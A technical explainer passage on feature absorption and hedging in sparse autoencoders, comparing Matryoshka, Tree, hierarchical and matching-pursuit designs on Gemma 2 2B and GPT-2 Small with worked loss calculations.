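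| Dictionary | Error, first portion | Active latents, first portion | Error, full dictionary | Active latents, full dictionary | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | $1 + 3\lambda$ |
| Absorbed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $2 + \lambda$ |

An ordinary SAE measures reconstruction error only for the full dictionary, so absorption gives the lower loss at any positive $\lambda$. Here an inactive parent leaves the first portion of the dictionary with nothing to output, which adds 1 to that portion's error. The clean dictionary therefore has the lower loss when $1 + 3\lambda < 2 + \lambda$, or $\lambda < \tfrac{1}{2}$, regardless of how often the child occurs. With an L1 penalty, the loss along the proof's path of partly absorbed weights is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$, so a small penalty leaves a small amount of partial absorption.

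The protection depends on the order of the latents. A parent and child in the same portion are always included together, so the loss does not prevent absorption between them. A strong child can also be placed in an earlier portion than its parent. Suppose the parent appears alone on 20% of inputs with strength 1, and the child appears with it on another 5% with strength 5. Leaving the child out of the first portion adds an average error of $0.05 \times 25 = 1.25$, while leaving out the parent-only inputs adds 0.20. The first portion will therefore learn a latent for the child with the parent merged in. The parent's own latent then comes later and can stay inactive on the child's inputs without adding error.

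### From "Lily" to first letters

Bussmann and colleagues first trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on a tree of artificial features. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the features with only slight mixing. Costa and colleagues later adapted this benchmark for matching pursuit, but in their test the Matryoshka SAE distorted sibling features.

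Feature absorption also appeared in SAEs trained on a four-layer TinyStories model. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". The matching latent in an SAE with 1,000 latents did not fire on "Lily", because a new latent for that name fired instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general latent for female words still fired on both names.

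The main test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 65,536 latents with five nested portions, the smallest holding 2,048. They compared them with ordinary SAEs trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 5% | 49% |
| Latents needed per letter | 1 | 3 |
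| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

We should expect reconstruction to get somewhat worse when absorption falls. Single-latent probes on 35 classification tasks also did better with Matryoshka SAEs than with BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 tested. The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

These absorption figures come from the 2024 release of SAEBench, which could miss partial absorption. The 2025 version counts it, and Karvonen and colleagues still found the least absorption in Matryoshka SAEs on the same layer, at the same width and at L0 values from 40 to 200. They report a 30 to 40% advantage for hierarchical designs on absorption and on a test of removing spurious correlations. Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs but clearly in every other design.

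Matryoshka also had the best single-latent probing scores in that L0 range, though all the designs scored similarly. Below an L0 of 100, it ranked fifth of seven on how well the language model performed when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. Above an L0 of 200, it often lost its lead on the other tests. Its advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model handling the tested concepts less well.

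### The narrow portion mixes in the child

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso object that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases feature hedging. They demonstrated hedging in an SAE with one latent, which is equivalent to the first portion of a Matryoshka SAE when that portion contains only one latent.

Take their example, with the parent on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so that the child is present in a fifth of the parent's cases. Suppose the parent's latent fires at 1 whenever the parent is present and its column is $f_1 + h f_2$. The average squared error of the first portion on those inputs is

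$$0.8\,h^2 + 0.2\,(1-h)^2$$

The error is lowest at $h = 0.2$, where it is 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a pure parent column. The best single direction is therefore $f_1 + 0.2 f_2$. If the latent's value can also vary with the input, the best $h$ rises to about 0.24, which agrees with the measured value of a quarter.

In general, $h$ equals the share of the parent's cases that contain the child. A latent for words that start with S would take on very little of "short", but a parent with one dominant child would take on a lot of that child. Unlike an absorbed latent, the mixed latent still fires on every case of the parent if nesting is strict. An absorption test does not detect the harm that mixing does when someone steers the model by adding the latent's column to its activations, or when the child sometimes occurs without the parent and makes the latent fire.

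Hedging also occurs in SAEs trained on language models. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents on Gemma 2 2B and kept training. The new latent learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links. They repeated this kind of measurement across dictionary sizes and found far worse hedging at 4,096 latents and below. The smallest portion in the Gemma experiment falls within that range.

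Their remedy balances the two faults, since hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder row and absorption subtracts some. They multiply each portion's loss by a weight $\beta_m$, and setting every inner portion's weight to zero gives an ordinary SAE. In artificial data with one parent and three equally common children, an inner weight of 0.25 made the two effects cancel almost exactly. However, they started training from the correct answer, so the experiment shows that a balance exists but not that training would find it.

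No single weight works for every child feature. When the three children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the cases where the parent did, the best compromise still left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one.

They trained ten SAEs for each setting on Gemma 2 2B, with 32,768 latents, five portions and an L0 of 40. They gave each portion three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had about 32% of the weight of the full dictionary. This improved probing and reduced splitting compared with both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka, and absorption stayed low. When Bussmann and colleagues tried weights proportional to the number of latents each portion adds, absorption got worse. With their five portions, that rule would give the smallest about 6% of the weight of the full dictionary, which may have been too little.

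Another of their experiments fits the hedging account. When they blocked the larger portions' losses from adjusting the earlier latents, absorption fell further at low L0, but probing performance worsened, as expected if hedging had grown. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a post accompanying a set of trained autoencoders, gives this as the reason for leaving the losses connected. Connecting the losses also reduces hedging in the two-feature example. If the parent column contains some of the child, the full dictionary has an error whenever the parent appears alone, because no latent can subtract the excess. Adding that error, $0.8h^2$, to the first portion's loss lowers the best $h$ from 0.2 to about 0.11.

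The objection is sound, but it does not cancel the benefit, because Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery of the five designs in the original SynthSAEBench comparison, where hedging counts against them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out a problem unrelated to hedging, which is that nested training does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

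### Building the links into the dictionary

A Matryoshka dictionary orders its latents but doesn't specify which latent is the parent of which. Two later designs add these parent-child links and let a child latent fire only when its parent does.

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) attach a small SAE to every latent of an ordinary TopK SAE. The small SAE runs only when the latent it is attached to, called the general latent here, is active. It works in four or eight dimensions, and only the strongest of its 16 or 64 sublatents fires. For example, one general latent for marriage had sublatents for divorce and engagement. The output adds the contributions of the general latents and their sublatents, following the finding by Park and colleagues that a child's vector is its parent's plus a refinement. The loss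 also includes the reconstruction error of the general latents alone, with a weight of 0.1.

The hierarchical SAE was trained on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using text from Wikipedia. It showed less absorption than a TopK SAE on the SAEBench first-letter test, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary widened. The extra structure adds little computation because most of the small SAEs stay inactive. A version with 64 sublatents reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE that took four times as much computation to run.

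However, the comparison was not at equal sparsity. With 32 general latents active, up to 32 sublatents can also fire, and absorption on Gemma usually falls as more latents fire, so part of the improvement could come from the extra active latents. Muchane and colleagues compared their design only with TopK, so it is unknown how it compares with Matryoshka.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, learn the links during training. They divide the latents into two or four levels and assign each latent a parent on an earlier level, or none. If $f_i$ is a latent's ordinary value and $p$ is its parent, its final value is

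$$f_i^* = \begin{cases} f_i & \text{if } f_p^* > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A latent without a parent keeps its ordinary value. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each level, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Every few thousand steps, the training procedure reassigns children that have stopped firing to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

For an assigned pair, this rule makes full absorption impossible because the child can't fire unless the parent does. It also removes the incentive for absorption, since an input with the child needs two active latents whether or not the child's column contains the parent. The parent could still fire at a tiny value, but the nested loss discourages this because the earlier level has to reconstruct the input without the child.

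Unassigned pairs have no such protection, and a tree leaves many pairs unassigned because each latent can have only one parent. For example, "short" starts with S and is also an adjective and a word about size. A latent for "short" could have "adjective" as its parent and still absorb "starts with S". The same limit applies to the sublatents of Muchane and colleagues.

That may be why the links added little on the first-letter test. On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80, Tree SAEs absorbed about as little as Matryoshka SAEs, and both absorbed less than TopK. The nested loss, which Tree and Matryoshka SAEs share, probably accounts for most of this reduction. Tree SAEs did reconstruct better than the other two. Their main drawback is that they have more dead latents, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure, although reallocation brought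 the number close to zero in one four-level run.

Two latents can fire together without being parent and child in meaning. In one Tree SAE, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly wherever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. Cao and colleagues therefore also check whether both columns resemble the direction of a probe for the child. Far more pairs passed this check in Tree SAEs than in the other designs, but some of the assigned pairs failed it.

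Dalili and Mahdavi had found more letter absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in TopK on GPT-2 Small, with a dictionary of the same size. Cao and colleagues found the opposite on the same model, so the choice of model cannot explain why Dalili and Mahdavi's result differed from the ones on Gemma. Cao and colleagues also trained matching pursuit SAEs, which reconstructed best of all the designs but had significantly more absorption and splitting than TopK. Chanin had found the same pattern on Gemma 2 2B.

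### Nested losses with pursuit or a transcoder

The nested loss doesn't require a threshold-based encoder, so it can be combined with matching pursuit. Suppose the first portion contains only the parent's column $f_1$, and the full dictionary adds the merged column $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. On the input $f_1 + f_2$, pursuit over the full dictionary picks the merged latent and leaves the parent's at zero. If training keeps those values when it evaluates the first portion, that portion has an error of 2, compared with 1 for a clean dictionary, so the loss discourages merging as it does in a Matryoshka SAE.

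Running pursuit separately on each portion would defeat the purpose. With only the parent's column to choose from, the encoder picks it at full strength, and the error is 1 whether or not the later column is merged. The first portion's training error would therefore not show that the parent's latent was inactive in use. Encoders with a fixed threshold avoid this problem because removing some latents does not change the values of the others.

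For a transcoder, the strength of the protection depends on the layer. Suppose the MLP writes $u_1$ for the parent and $u_2$ for the child, at right angles. A silent parent then adds $\|u_1\|^2$ to the first portion's error, and separate latents win when

$$\lambda < \tfrac{1}{2}\|u_1\|^2$$

Nested training should therefore reduce absorption of parent features that the layer writes strongly, but have little effect on those it barely uses. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders use nested training, so their absorption scores would test this prediction.
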